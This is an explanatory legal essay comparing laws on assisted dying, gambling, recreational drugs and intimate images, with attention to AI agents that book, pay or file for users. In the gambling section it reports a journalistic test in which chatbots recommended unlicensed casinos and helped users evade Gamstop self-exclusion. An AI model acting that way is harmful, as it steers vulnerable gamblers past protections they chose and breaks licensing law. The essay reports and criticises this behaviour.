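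In 2023 Germany's parliament rejected two bills that would have set up a procedure for checking whether a person's decision to die was free. The main check is therefore a criminal trial after the death. In 2024 courts in Berlin and Essen each sentenced a doctor to three years in prison for helping a patient whose decision, the judges found, had not been free. Germany has fewer formal conditions than Canada or Oregon, but a helper in Germany can be less certain of acting lawfully.

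Italy's Constitutional Court created a much smaller exception in 2019. It exempted from punishment people who help a patient die, if the patient depends on life-sustaining treatment, has an irreversible illness, finds the suffering intolerable and can decide freely. Such a patient could already choose to die by refusing treatment, and the court saw no sufficient reason to forbid help with a quicker death.

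*Fine vita* (Esposito, 2026), a commentary critical even of this exception, reports that two judgments in 2026 kept the requirement of life-sustaining treatment and confirmed that Italy's regions may organise the service but not decide who qualifies. A national bill has stalled in the Senate. Few people have used the exception. In May 2026, one of the bill's rapporteurs, quoted in Avvenire's *Si farà una legge sul suicidio assistito?* (2026), put the number at 15.

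### Prohibition in Britain

Assisting a suicide remains a crime in England and Wales. The House of Commons approved a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults in 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026 after members proposed more than 1,200 amendments. An almost identical bill lost by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, as Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports. That bill would have required patients to have a prognosis of less than six months and the approval of two doctors and an expert panel.

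The Scottish Parliament had rejected its own assisted dying bill by 69 votes to 57 on 17 March. Scotland has no specific offence of assisting a suicide, so a helper could be charged with murder or culpable homicide, and it is unclear how much help would be enough for a charge. Jersey and the Isle of Man, which make their own laws, have approved assisted dying. Both laws were awaiting royal assent in September, according to the Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*.

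### Access and safeguards

Supporters of wide access argue first from autonomy. If a competent adult may refuse a ventilator and die, they see little reason to deny help to another adult who is suffering as badly but does not depend on a machine. They also argue that a ban moves some deaths abroad instead of preventing them. Travel costs money, and people with a progressive illness may leave while they can still manage the journey and die earlier than they would have chosen at home.

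Opponents worry most about pressure on people who are disabled, depressed or dependent on their families. The Irish Times' *Scottish parliament votes against legalising assisted dying after emotional debate* (2026) quotes the campaign group Care Not Killing, which named victims of domestic abuse among those at risk and said that a quarter of the people who would benefit from palliative care in the country do not get it. People who lack good care may ask to die partly for that reason. This is a serious objection to calling the choice free, although a ban on assisted dying would not provide that care.

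Doctors' predictions of how long a patient will live can also be unreliable. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of parliament, told the Commons that when he has to say whether a patient has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right". This damages the case for the bill he was opposing, which relies on such predictions. It has much less force against the Dutch and Canadian laws, which do not require a prognosis, though opponents consider those laws too broad for other reasons.

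Advance requests are the hardest case for anyone who bases assisted dying on consent. Alex Schadenberg of the Euthanasia Prevention Coalition asks who would decide, once a patient has dementia, that the conditions in an old document have been met. The Canadian bill would require two independent assessors to confirm that the patient is suffering intolerably, and the justice minister has said that a patient who remained content would not qualify. These safeguards would reduce the risk of killing someone who no longer wants to die, but they would also replace part of the patient's consent with the assessors' judgement.

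### Residence and travel

Many jurisdictions restrict assisted dying to their residents. The Australian Capital Territory requires 12 months' residence unless the applicant obtains an exemption, according to law firm Barry Nilsson's overview, *Voluntary assisted dying in Australia* (2025). Canada requires applicants to be eligible for its publicly funded health services, which excludes most visitors.

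Oregon and Vermont have dropped their residency requirements. An Oregon doctor sued in 2021, arguing that the American constitution did not let the state deny non-residents medical care that it allowed residents. Oregon agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop enforcing the rule, and its legislature repealed it in 2023. Vermont repealed its own rule that year after a woman from Connecticut sued. The constitutional argument is far from settled, since both states dropped their rules before any court ruled on it, and a federal judge rejected a similar challenge to New Jersey's rule in 2024.

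Oregon has repealed its residency requirement, so a patient from Idaho can seek an assessment in Portland but must still meet Oregon's medical conditions. The repeal did not change Idaho's criminal law, which forbids assisting a suicide. Whether that law covers a friend who arranges the trip from Boise, when the death is lawful in Oregon, depends on how far a state's criminal law reaches beyond its borders.

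England has dealt with this problem mainly through prosecution policy. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether her husband would be prosecuted if he helped her travel to Switzerland to die. In R (Purdy) v Director of Public Prosecutions (2009), the House of Lords held that the uncertainty interfered with her right to respect for private life. It ordered the Director, who must approve any prosecution for assisting suicide, to publish the factors that would guide his decision.

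The resulting policy of 2010 makes prosecution less likely if the person had reached a voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision to die, and if the helper acted wholly from compassion and gave only minor help. Prosecution is more likely if the helper was paid, helped several people who did not know each other, or gave a stranger specific information through a website. The policy gives nobody immunity, but prosecutions of relatives are rare. Most of these factors would favour a husband who booked two flights to Zurich, but nearly all would count against a company whose software did the same for many customers for a fee.

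In 2016, Scottish judges declined to require Scotland's chief prosecutor to publish a similar policy. The legal risk of helping someone make the same journey is therefore harder to assess in Scotland than in England.

The European Convention on Human Rights does not require states to let people travel abroad for help to die. Dániel Karsai, a Hungarian lawyer with a fatal disease that was gradually paralysing him, complained that Hungary would punish anyone who helped him die, even in a country where the help was lawful. In Karsai v Hungary (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against him by six votes to one. It gave states wide discretion because assisted dying raises sensitive moral questions and most member states still forbid it. It also found that Hungary could try to stop people from avoiding the ban by going abroad.

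Karsai also argued that Hungary let patients on life support die by refusing treatment but gave him no comparable option. The court answered that refusing treatment is a recognised part of the right to informed consent and differs from asking for help to die. Italy's judges had treated the two situations as similar enough to justify an exception.

### Electronic communication in Australia

In Australia, help to die that is lawful in person can be a crime if given by email. A 2005 federal law makes it an offence to use a "carriage service", which includes telephone, email and the internet, to send material that encourages suicide or gives instruction in a method, if the sender intends someone to use it for that purpose. The maximum fine exceeds A$300,000. Parliament created the offence years before any of the current state assisted dying schemes began, to target suicide websites and attempts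 to get round a ban on importing suicide kits.

Nicholas Carr, a doctor authorised under Victoria's scheme, asked the Federal Court to declare that a death under that scheme was not "suicide" for the purposes of the offence. He argued that the word excluded a death that the law gives a person the right to choose. In *Carr v Attorney-General (Cth)* (2023), Justice Abraham declared that such a death was suicide. The judge reasoned that the word ordinarily means intentionally taking one's own life, and that parliament could hardly have meant to make an exception for a right that did not exist in 2005. Records of the 2005 debate also showed that legislators knew the offence might cover conversations between doctors and patients.

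Carr also relied on a clause stating that the federal offences were not meant to limit state law. Justice Abraham held that such a clause cannot resolve a direct conflict, because the Australian constitution gives federal law priority. She added that Carr's reading would give the same federal crime a different scope in each state, which parliament was unlikely to have intended. Victoria requires doctors to explain to patients how to take the drug, and under the ruling they may do this in person but not by telephone.

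The judgment seems to read the statute correctly, but the result is hard to defend as policy. It is hardest on people who live far from a participating doctor or are too ill to travel. Research published by the University of Queensland (2026) in March found that practitioners in other countries thought video consultations could make the process safer by allowing more conversations with the patient and family. Outside Australia, practitioners usually choose between video and a visit on clinical grounds.

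The offence has not been amended. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill to exempt assisted dying from it, but the bill lapsed without a final vote (Kate Chaney, *Australia prevents telehealth for voluntary assisted dying consults*, 2026). In July 2026 the governing Labor Party's conference resolved to repeal the restriction through a conscience vote. Five state and territory health ministers asked the federal government to lift it in late October, but it was still in force on 9 November, according to *Why can't a doctor discuss assisted dying over the phone?* (2026), an explainer by the National Secular Lobby, an advocacy group that supports repeal.

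Ferris (2023), in a note for Australia's Parliamentary Library, mentions the alternative of issuing guidelines against prosecuting people who follow state law, an option legal academics had called workable but not ideal. This would resemble the English solution after Purdy and have the same weakness, since the conduct would still be a crime.

### When clerical help counts as assistance

A user might ask an AI agent to find an application form for an assisted death, book an appointment, pay a fee or file documents. In England, these acts can count as assistance if the person doing them intends to help with a suicide. Section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961 covers any act "capable of encouraging or assisting" a suicide, and since 2010 the prosecution has not had to show that a suicide or an attempt followed.

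The best guide is the case of Daniel James, a young man paralysed in a rugby accident who died in Switzerland in 2008. His parents had helped him send documents to Dignitas, paid it, arranged the travel and flown with him. The Director of Public Prosecutions concluded that there was enough evidence to convict them, but decided that prosecuting them was not in the public interest. An AI agent could do everything the parents did before the flight.

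An agent takes less legal risk by finding a form for a user than by filing it. An English judge held in 1983 that distributing a booklet about suicide was not in itself an offence, and that the supplier had to intend it to help someone who was considering suicide. By the same reasoning, an agent that explains Swiss law or links to a public form to help a student with an essay gives no criminal assistance. If the agent fills in the form with the user's medical history and submits it, an innocent purpose is much harder to claim.

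Knowing the purpose of a trip also changes the legal position on booking it. A travel website sells a ticket to Zurich without information about why the passenger is going, but an agent with access to the user's email may have read the letter confirming the date of the assisted death. If a human assistant who had read that letter would risk prosecution for booking the flight, the agent's operator should not assume that the booking is harmless just because it looks routine.

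Where the death itself would be lawful, clerical help is usually lawful too. Canada's Criminal Code expressly protects anyone who helps a practitioner provide an assisted death under the statutory conditions, or who helps the patient take a prescribed drug at the patient's explicit request. A Dutch patient's daughter can phone the doctor to ask for an appointment, though she could not lawfully take the doctor's place. In Germany, the main concern for an AI agent making a booking would be whether the user's decision was free, which would be hard to establish from a few messages.

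Australia is the exception, and its law is hard for an AI agent to work within. A doctor who may not send instructions electronically can drive to the patient's house, but an agent has only electronic means. The offence doesn't cover every message about assisted dying. An email asking a clinic in Melbourne for an assessment appointment is probably lawful, because it neither gives instruction in a method nor encourages suicide. Forwarding a doctor's written instructions on how to take the drug is probably an offence. Barry Nilsson's *Court confirms that it's an offence to provide voluntary assisted dying services* recommends keeping all material about assisted dying off carriage services. That goes further than the judgment requires, but it is understandable advice for doctors who face a criminal charge if they misjudge a message. White, Close and Del Villar, who study health law, report that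 in some parts of the country prescriptions for assisted dying are sent by post or delivered by hand.

If an agent books an assessment with a doctor, the doctor can examine the person, ask about pressure from relatives and refuse, a safeguard that most other help an agent could give lacks. Paying a foreign association or arranging the final journey comes later, and the association and its doctor may be the only ones who check the person's state of mind between the agent's act and the death. A typed request to an agent may come from someone in a passing crisis who would not qualify under the Dutch, Canadian or Oregon rules, and whose decision a German court would not regard as free.

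## When are gambling and drug use unlawful even between willing adults?

In gambling and drug cases, courts rarely have to decide whether someone really agreed, though they may have to when one person injures another or helps them to die. A bet or a drug sale is itself an agreement, so where the law forbids the transaction, proving that both sides were willing is no defence. The outcome depends on whether the supplier had a licence, where the transaction took place, and whether the law punishes the customer, the supplier or the person who brought them together.

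### Why agreement makes no difference

Gambling and drug sales can harm outsiders, such as a gambler's family, and sellers may cheat their customers or sell to children. Licensing deals with these risks by letting a regulator revoke the licence of a seller who breaks its conditions. If a customer's consent were a defence to selling without a licence, sellers would have little reason to apply for one.

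Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society must tolerate gambling, but he could not decide whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house. The keeper only helps people do what they are free to do, yet he profits from their excess and so has a reason to encourage it. Mill declined to say whether this justified the "moral anomaly" of punishing the accessory (the keeper) while the principal (the gambler) goes free. Many modern gambling laws do the same, punishing the company that takes the bet but not the player.

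### The customer's location in Great Britain

Until November 2014, an online gambling company needed a British licence only if it kept some of its equipment in Great Britain, so a company with all its equipment in Gibraltar could serve British customers without one. Under the *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014*, a company now also needs a licence if people use its gambling facilities in Great Britain and it knows, or should know, that they do or are likely to. The 2014 Act's official notes confirm that a company without the required licence commits an offence under section 33 of the Gambling Act 2005.

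The law firm Fieldfisher describes the change as a move from the "point of supply" to the "point of consumption". This slightly oversimplifies the change, because a company with equipment in Great Britain, such as a server in Leeds, still needs a licence even if all its customers are abroad.

The Gambling Commission's *Remote Gambling Bill receives royal assent* (2014) presented the Act as protection for people who gamble online or by telephone. The Gibraltar Betting and Gaming Association thought the new rules would do consumers more harm than good and challenged them in the High Court. The court rejected the challenge in October 2014.

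An adult in Great Britain who plays on an unlicensed gambling site commits no offence. In the earlier example of the poker player in London, only the operator would be liable if it had no British licence.

It is less clear whether the agent itself needs a licence. Section 13 of the Gambling Act 2005 defines a "betting intermediary" as someone who provides a service designed to help other people make or accept bets, and betting intermediaries need a licence. A company that sells an agent for betting on football would probably fit this definition, but a general assistant that places one bet on the Grand National probably would not, because it wasn't designed for betting.

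The advertising rules reach further than the licensing rules. The 2005 Act makes it an offence to advertise unlawful gambling, and its definition of advertising includes doing anything to encourage people to use gambling facilities. Under the *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014*, the rules on remote advertising can apply simply because people could use the facilities in Great Britain. A chatbot's warm recommendation of an offshore casino arguably fits this wording, although whether the chatbot's operator would be the advertiser is untested.

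### State and federal law in the United States

American states make most of the country's gambling law, and their rules vary widely. Nevada has licensed casinos since 1931, while Utah forbids nearly all gambling. States also differ over whom they punish. New York's penal code exempts a mere "player" but punishes anyone else who knowingly gives material help to unlawful gambling. A New Yorker who bets with an illegal bookmaker therefore commits no state gambling offence, but a company that charges to place the bet for him might.

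The federal Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 depends on these state laws. It forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting card payments, transfers or cheques for an online bet that is unlawful under federal or state law in the place where someone initiates, receives or otherwise makes it. The maximum sentence is five years. Federal regulations also require banks and card networks to have procedures to block such payments. The Act does not punish players or legalize any bet that a state forbids.

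### Where does an online bet take place?

The 2006 Act applies to bets that are unlawful where they are made, but an online bet involves at least two places. In *California v Iipay Nation of Santa Ysabel* (2018), a Native American tribe had offered online bingo to people across California from servers in its casino. Federal law let the tribe run bingo on its own land. The tribe argued that the game took place on its servers, and that customers at home were only sending instructions to those servers.

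The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that customers gambled where they were when they placed their bets. They were outside tribal land, in a place where the bets were unlawful. Under the 2006 Act, a bet had to be lawful both where the customer initiated it and where the tribe received it.

*West Flagler Associates v Haaland* (2023) concerned an agreement between Florida and the Seminole Tribe that let people bet on sport by phone from anywhere in the state. The agreement "deemed" each bet to take place where the tribe's servers were. Two rival gambling companies sued the federal government for letting the agreement take effect. A trial judge ruled for them and refused to accept what she called a fiction about location.

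The appeal court in Washington reversed her decision. It held that federal law allowed the agreement to mention betting outside tribal land, but that the federal approval authorised betting only on tribal land. The court did not hold that a bet takes place at the server. Florida law determined whether a person in a Miami flat could lawfully place a bet.

The two decisions can be reconciled because Florida's legislature had approved the phone betting, while California had not authorised the tribe's online bingo. A legislature can choose to treat a bet as made at the server under its own law, but a gambling business cannot make that choice for it.

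Using an AI agent would probably not change the result in the California case. If a user in San Diego tells an agent on a Nevada server to buy a bingo card, the user still initiates the bet in San Diego. Neither ruling settles where a bet begins when the agent places it under a standing instruction. Suppose a user in Nevada tells the agent to bet up to $50 a week on horses it considers undervalued, then spends a month in Utah. The user gave the instruction in Nevada, the agent chooses each bet on a server somewhere else, and the user is in Utah when the money leaves the account. The safest course for an agent would be to check the user's location before every bet, as licensed American betting apps already do.

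### Bets or financial contracts?

An event contract typically pays a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi, an American company, runs an exchange where people trade such contracts, including some on who will win a match. States regard these as sports bets. Kalshi argues that they are "swaps", a type of financial derivative, and that only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, may regulate them on its exchange.

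Four federal appeal courts have ruled on Kalshi's sports contracts, three of them in favor of the states. National Law Review's *Prediction Markets Overview* explains the reasoning in the first three cases. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, holding that the contracts are probably swaps and that federal law displaces the state's gambling laws. The Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada. It reasoned that whether a match takes place may have financial consequences, but that a contract on who wins is a sports bet. If indirect effects on sponsors and local businesses were enough to create a swap, the court reasoned, the term would have no limit. It also thought Kalshi could comply with state law by blocking customers based on their location.

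The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio and Tennessee on 25 September 2026. ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* notes that the decision concerned only preliminary orders, so the underlying cases continue. In November the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one for Maryland, and each judge gave a different opinion, as CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws* reports. One judge in the majority thought the contracts were not swaps. The other assumed they might be, but found no clear sign that Congress had meant to displace state gambling law. The dissenting judge thought they were swaps.

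The Supreme Court has not yet said whether it will decide the question. New Jersey asked it to on 2 September, according to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Two other companies, Robinhood and Crypto.com, have asked it to review their losses to Nevada. Protos' *Supreme Court to decide tax bill for prediction market operators* gives 7 December as the deadline for responses in all three cases.

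On 4 December the CFTC finalised a rule asserting its authority to approve certain disputed event contracts (Keely, 2026, *CFTC Rule Adds New Twist To Prediction Markets' Legal Brawl*). The rule may help prediction-market companies, but it is unlikely to end the dispute, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision means American courts no longer have to accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute.

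States have gone beyond civil orders. In late October, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The CFTC has sued 12 states, according to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi platform*.

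In another case about location, New York's attorney general sought an order against unlicensed gambling "within or from" the state, where Kalshi has its headquarters. *Kalshi Faces New York Court Hearing That Could Restrict Prediction Market Trading* (Coin Insider) reports that Kalshi feared the order would close its exchange to the whole country, but the state denied intending that. The two sides then agreed on a much narrower restriction. *Judge Bars Kalshi Sports Trades For New Yorkers Under 21* (Setty, 2026) reports that Kalshi must keep users in New York who are under 21 out of its sports contracts while the case continues.

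Software can trade on Kalshi's exchange, so an AI agent may face this disagreement. If a user in Newark asks for a $20 contract on Sunday's game, the Third Circuit would treat the contract as a federally regulated derivative. The Ninth Circuit would treat the same contract, bought by a user in Las Vegas, as a sports bet with a company that has no Nevada licence. An agent that read only Kalshi's account of the law would treat both purchases as legal.

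### Providers in India and players in Japan

Indian courts long distinguished games of skill from games of chance, which let companies offer rummy and fantasy cricket for money in much of the country. The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, which Parliament passed in August 2025, forbids offering online games in which users pay in the hope of winning money, whether skill or chance decides the result. The ban also covers services offered in India from abroad. Several large Indian companies closed their money games within days of the vote. Others challenged the Act, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court took over the cases pending in the high courts.

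The Act does not punish players. Offering a money game carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees (roughly US$115,000), or both. Advertising one carries up to two years in prison. Banks and anyone else who facilitates payments for these games face the same maximum sentence as those who offer them. This payment rule is the most relevant to an AI agent, because an agent that pays a poker game's entry fee for a user in Mumbai may be doing what the law forbids payment companies to do, even though the user commits no offence under the Act.

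In Japan, players as well as operators commit an offence. Simple gambling carries a fine of up to 500,000 yen, and habitual gambling carries up to three years in prison. The offence does not cover Japanese citizens who gamble abroad, so the player in Tokyo could lawfully enter a poker tournament on a holiday in London. In 2025 Japan also banned online posts that direct people in the country to internet casinos, though without a specific penalty. The ban seems meant to prevent conduct such as a chatbot giving a user in Osaka a list of these casinos.

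South Korea is stricter about its citizens gambling abroad. WRAL's *Smoking Marijuana Is Legal in Canada, Unless You're South Korean* reported in 2018 that prosecutors frequently indict people who return from gambling in foreign casinos. Koreans may lawfully gamble at one casino in their own country, so South Korea does not treat all casino gambling as wrong.

### AI systems that recommend unlicensed casinos

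Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, ran the largest test of how chatbots handle these laws. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes how reporters tested seven chatbots in ten European countries over two weeks. Using each country's language, they asked for things like the casinos with the biggest bonuses or sites that did not require proof of age. The chatbots recommended sites without a licence anywhere in Europe in three quarters of their replies.

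Some of the reporters' requests invited a bad answer, but others were ordinary. When they asked in Greece for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT listed ten, all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Several chatbots also explained how software could give users access to unlicensed sites. This advice can undermine the British licensing rule in particular, because an operator that cannot tell where a customer is may be able to say it did not know anyone was playing in Great Britain.

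Peigné and Portocarrero found that, of the systems tested, Anthropic's chatbot Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators. The technology site AlienWP reports that Meta AI recommended unlicensed casinos in response to 27 of 30 prompts, Gemini in response to 26 and ChatGPT in response to 22. These figures are second-hand and need some caution.

The overall figure may understate the problem, because a licence from one European country is often not valid in another. Austrian courts, for example, have repeatedly treated casinos with Maltese licences as illegal in Austria. But the figure does not show how often ordinary users get such answers, since the reporters chose prompts that were likely to expose a weakness. Companies have also released newer models since March. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026), an entry in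 its AI incident monitor, classifies the case as direct harm to vulnerable people. That goes beyond the evidence, because the reporters measured recommendations and did not trace any gambler's losses.

The chatbots' most worrying answers concerned self-exclusion. In Britain, people can ask a scheme called Gamstop to block them from all licensed gambling websites for up to five years, and those sites must then turn them away even if they change their minds. The law gives more weight to a person's earlier refusal than to their later consent. When the reporters asked for casinos "not on Gamstop", all seven chatbots recommended sites that might let a user get round the block.

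OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had refused to help with illicit behaviour and had offered lawful alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with the reporters' account, in which ChatGPT listed casinos outside the scheme and told players to do their own safety checks. Paulo Dimas of the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese research organisation, blamed the training data, saying that illegal operators fill the internet with promotional pages, which models then learn from. If he is right, an agent cannot judge whether a casino is lawful from how often or how favourably websites mention it. It would have to check the register kept by the regulator where the user is.

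Defenders of a more permissive approach could point out that licensing often fails to keep players on licensed sites. Yield Sec, a market intelligence firm that Peigné and Portocarrero cite, estimates that illegal operators took 71 per cent of online gambling revenue in the European Union in 2024. This is hard to check because illegal operators do not publish accounts. Even if the estimate is right, it does not justify an agent sending a user to an operator that may refuse to pay out winnings.

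### Five approaches to drugs

Nearly every country has joined the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which requires states to limit drugs, including cannabis, to medical and scientific use. Their laws on recreational use still vary widely, most clearly for cannabis.

Canada legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018, the second country to do so, as the South China Morning Post reported at the time. Adults may buy it from authorised shops and carry up to 30 grams in public. The minimum age is 18 in Alberta, 21 in Quebec and 19 elsewhere. Selling cannabis without authorisation is still a crime, as is taking it across the border, even to a place where it is legal.

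Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013 under tight controls. Only citizens and permanent residents may register, and each must choose one source: their own plants, a growers' club or a pharmacy, which sells up to 40 grams a month. Pharmacies identify customers by fingerprint, so neither a tourist nor a registered user's AI agent can buy there.

Germany has allowed adults to possess up to 25 grams of cannabis in public, and up to 50 grams and three plants at home, since April 2024. It has no general system of recreational cannabis shops, but non-profit associations may grow cannabis for their members, who must have lived in Germany for at least six months and must collect it in person. A user may possess recreational cannabis in either Toronto or Berlin, but an agent can lawfully order it for home delivery only in Toronto, from an authorised shop.

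In Portugal, possessing up to about ten days' supply of any drug for personal use has been an administrative offence since 2001. The police can confiscate the drug and send the user to a local commission, which may impose a fine or encourage treatment. Selling drugs is still a crime. People often wrongly say that Portugal has legalised drugs, and an agent that relied on this could help its user commit an administrative offence and a seller commit a crime.

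In the United States, about half the states allow recreational cannabis, but federal law does not. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v Raich* (2005) that Congress could forbid cannabis even when patients grew it at home for their own medical use under California law. A licensed shop in Denver therefore commits a federal offence with each sale, even though Colorado law allows it. Federal prosecutors rarely pursue such shops or their customers, but card networks generally refuse cannabis payments because of the federal ban, so an agent in Denver might be unable to pay for the product it chose.

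Singapore, Japan and South Korea prohibit recreational cannabis use. Japan had long punished possession but not use, which it made a crime in December 2024.

### Drug use abroad

A traveller from Singapore who smokes cannabis in Toronto has to consider Singapore's law as well as Canada's, while a traveller from Berlin has to consider only Canada's. Section 8A of Singapore's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1973* (Singapore Statutes Online) makes it an offence for citizens and permanent residents to consume controlled drugs abroad, and courts may treat them as if they had taken the drug in Singapore. The April 2018 version of the section applied to people whose drug use the authorities had established through urine tests.

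The Central Narcotics Bureau's *Misuse of Drugs Act (MDA)* lists the general penalty for drug consumption as one to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$20,000, or both. In its guidance for travellers, the Bureau, which enforces the drug laws, has advised people going to Thailand to avoid places where others smoke cannabis openly and to check what is in their food. Prosecutors use section 8A. In vLex's *DAC 916068—2014 & 8 Ors, Magistrate’s Appeal No 9168/2016/01-02*, the charges included taking methamphetamine and other drugs outside Singapore.

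Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Rationale of Applying Extra-Territorial Reach* (2023) explains that parliament added section 8A in 1998 to stop residents from going abroad to feed addictions that would later cause crime and social problems at home. The government saw no need to include foreigners on work or student passes, since it can deport them. This reasoning is persuasive for someone who flies to Bangkok every month to take drugs, but much weaker for a citizen who has lived in Vancouver for twenty years and uses cannabis there, for whom the section makes no exception.

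The list of drugs can also change at short notice. In September 2025 a Singapore minister told parliament that citizens and permanent residents who use "Kpods" (vapes containing the anaesthetic etomidate) abroad could now be prosecuted at home. MustShareNews' *S’poreans & PRs who use Kpods overseas can be prosecuted in S’pore* reports that this followed the decision to list etomidate as a controlled drug. An agent relying on an older list would have given its user the wrong answer.

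South Korea reaches a similar result without a special section. Article 3 of its Criminal Act applies Korean criminal law to citizens wherever they are, an example of the nationality principle. The Ministry of Justice cited this article in 2024 when it warned travellers about cannabis, according to Asia Business Daily's *Marijuana Use During Overseas Travel*. After Canada legalised cannabis, a Korean police chief said there "won't be an exception" for people who smoked where it was legal, Fortune reported in 2018. The maximum penalty at the time was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, then about $44,000, according to WRAL.

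Korean authorities cannot test every returning traveller. Filter's *Why South Korean and Japanese People Still Can’t (Legally) Smoke Weed* suggests that most Korean and Japanese users in Canada will never face prosecution, and reports that Japanese drug law also applies to citizens abroad. A low risk of detection does not make the conduct lawful, but it may explain why many travellers have never heard of the rule.

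Travellers who did not know what they were consuming have a better defence. *Accidental Cannabis Consumption Abroad* (Korean Law Demystified!, 2025) describes an airline crew member who had a doughnut and a drink containing cannabis at a Bangkok café in 2023, learned about it afterwards and reported it to the airport police. A detailed urine analysis found traces of the drug, but a hair test did not. Prosecutors decided not to take the case to trial but still recorded it as a drug offence. The crew member complained to the Constitutional Court, denying any intention to break the law, and won.

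The same defence would be harder to make for an agent that chose the café. If the agent had read a menu listing cannabis and knew its user was Korean, a human in its position could hardly claim to be surprised.

### People who help drug users

Laws that don't treat drug users as criminals usually still punish their suppliers. Singapore punishes both, and its Misuse of Drugs Act also covers people who help them. In the 2018 text, anyone who abets a drug offence is guilty of that offence and liable to the same punishment. Section 11A sets a minimum sentence of three years in prison for arranging a gathering knowing that someone will take drugs there, even if the organiser supplies none. Sending invitations and booking a room are routine tasks for an AI agent, but a person in Singapore who did them after reading in a message that someone would take drugs there would risk that sentence.

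Section 13 deals with help that crosses a border. One paragraph makes it an offence to help someone commit a drug offence abroad if the conduct is a crime there. A second paragraph covers any act in furtherance of conduct abroad that would be an offence under the Act if it took place in Singapore, even if that conduct is legal where it happens. Reserving cannabis at a shop in Toronto for a friend's holiday seems to fit this wording, even if the friend is Canadian and may lawfully buy it. The second paragraph probably applies only to helpers who are in Singapore, because the section expressly mentions help from abroad only where the drug offence itself takes place in Singapore.

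Section 8A depends on the user's citizenship or residence, but section 13 mentions neither, so section 13 is broader in that respect. An agent that checks only its user's nationality would miss the risk to a French tourist in a Singapore hotel who asks it to reserve cannabis for next week in Toronto.

### Who commits the offence in each place

The table covers adults and recreational use. "Intermediary" means someone who arranges or pays for the transaction without being the user or the supplier. Whether an AI agent's operator counts as an intermediary is mostly untested.

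| Place and activity | User | Supplier | Intermediary | Does the user's conduct abroad count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, online gambling | No offence | Offence without a licence | Possible offence if it runs a betting service without a licence or advertises unlawful gambling | No |
| United States, online gambling | No offence under the 2006 federal Act; state laws vary | Federal offence to accept payment for an unlawful bet; state offences | Depends on the state; New York punishes material help | Generally no |
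| India, online money games | No offence under the 2025 Act | Offence, including from abroad | Offence to advertise games or facilitate payments | No |
| Japan, gambling | Offence | Offence | Possible offence as an accomplice | No |
| South Korea, gambling | Offence, except at the one casino open to citizens and in other licensed forms | Offence without authorisation | Possible offence as an accomplice | Yes, for citizens |
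| Canada, cannabis | No offence within the limits | Offence without authorisation | Offence to sell or distribute without authorisation | No |
| Uruguay, cannabis | No offence for possession for personal use | Offence outside the state system | Possible offence if it arranges illegal supply | No |
| Germany, cannabis | No offence within the limits | Offence outside the permitted associations | Possible offence if it arranges illegal supply | No |
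| Portugal, all illegal drugs | Administrative offence for small amounts | Crime | Possible crime if it arranges supply | No |
| United States, cannabis | Federal offence to possess; lawful under some state laws | Federal offence, even with a state licence | Possible federal offence | Generally no |
| Singapore, controlled drugs | Offence | Offence | Offence to abet use or supply, or knowingly arrange a gathering for it | Yes, for citizens and permanent residents |
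| South Korea, cannabis | Offence | Offence | Possible offence as an accomplice | Yes, for citizens |

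## When does consent make sexual content lawful?

Whether a sexual image is lawful can depend on the consent of the person it depicts, the adult who looks at it, and the performer who takes part in the acts it shows. The same person may consent in one role and refuse in another. For example, a woman may agree to have sex on camera with her partner but refuse to let him post the film. Nobody's consent can make sexual material involving children lawful.

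### The person depicted

For intimate images of real adults, the offence is usually acting without their consent. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish such images online without consent, whether they are authentic or forged. The Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" by someone "free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation, or coercion". A forgery is covered only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, all 50 states already had some protection against the sharing of intimate images, but many did not cover AI forgeries.

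Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, prosecutors must prove more than a lack of consent. They must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the content is not a matter of public concern, and that the person shown did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, they must also prove that the person could reasonably expect privacy if the image is authentic, or did not consent to publication if it is forged. Agreeing to an image's creation or sending it to one person does not amount to consenting to its publication. Making a forgery without showing it to anyone is not an offence under the Act. The maximum sentence is two years.

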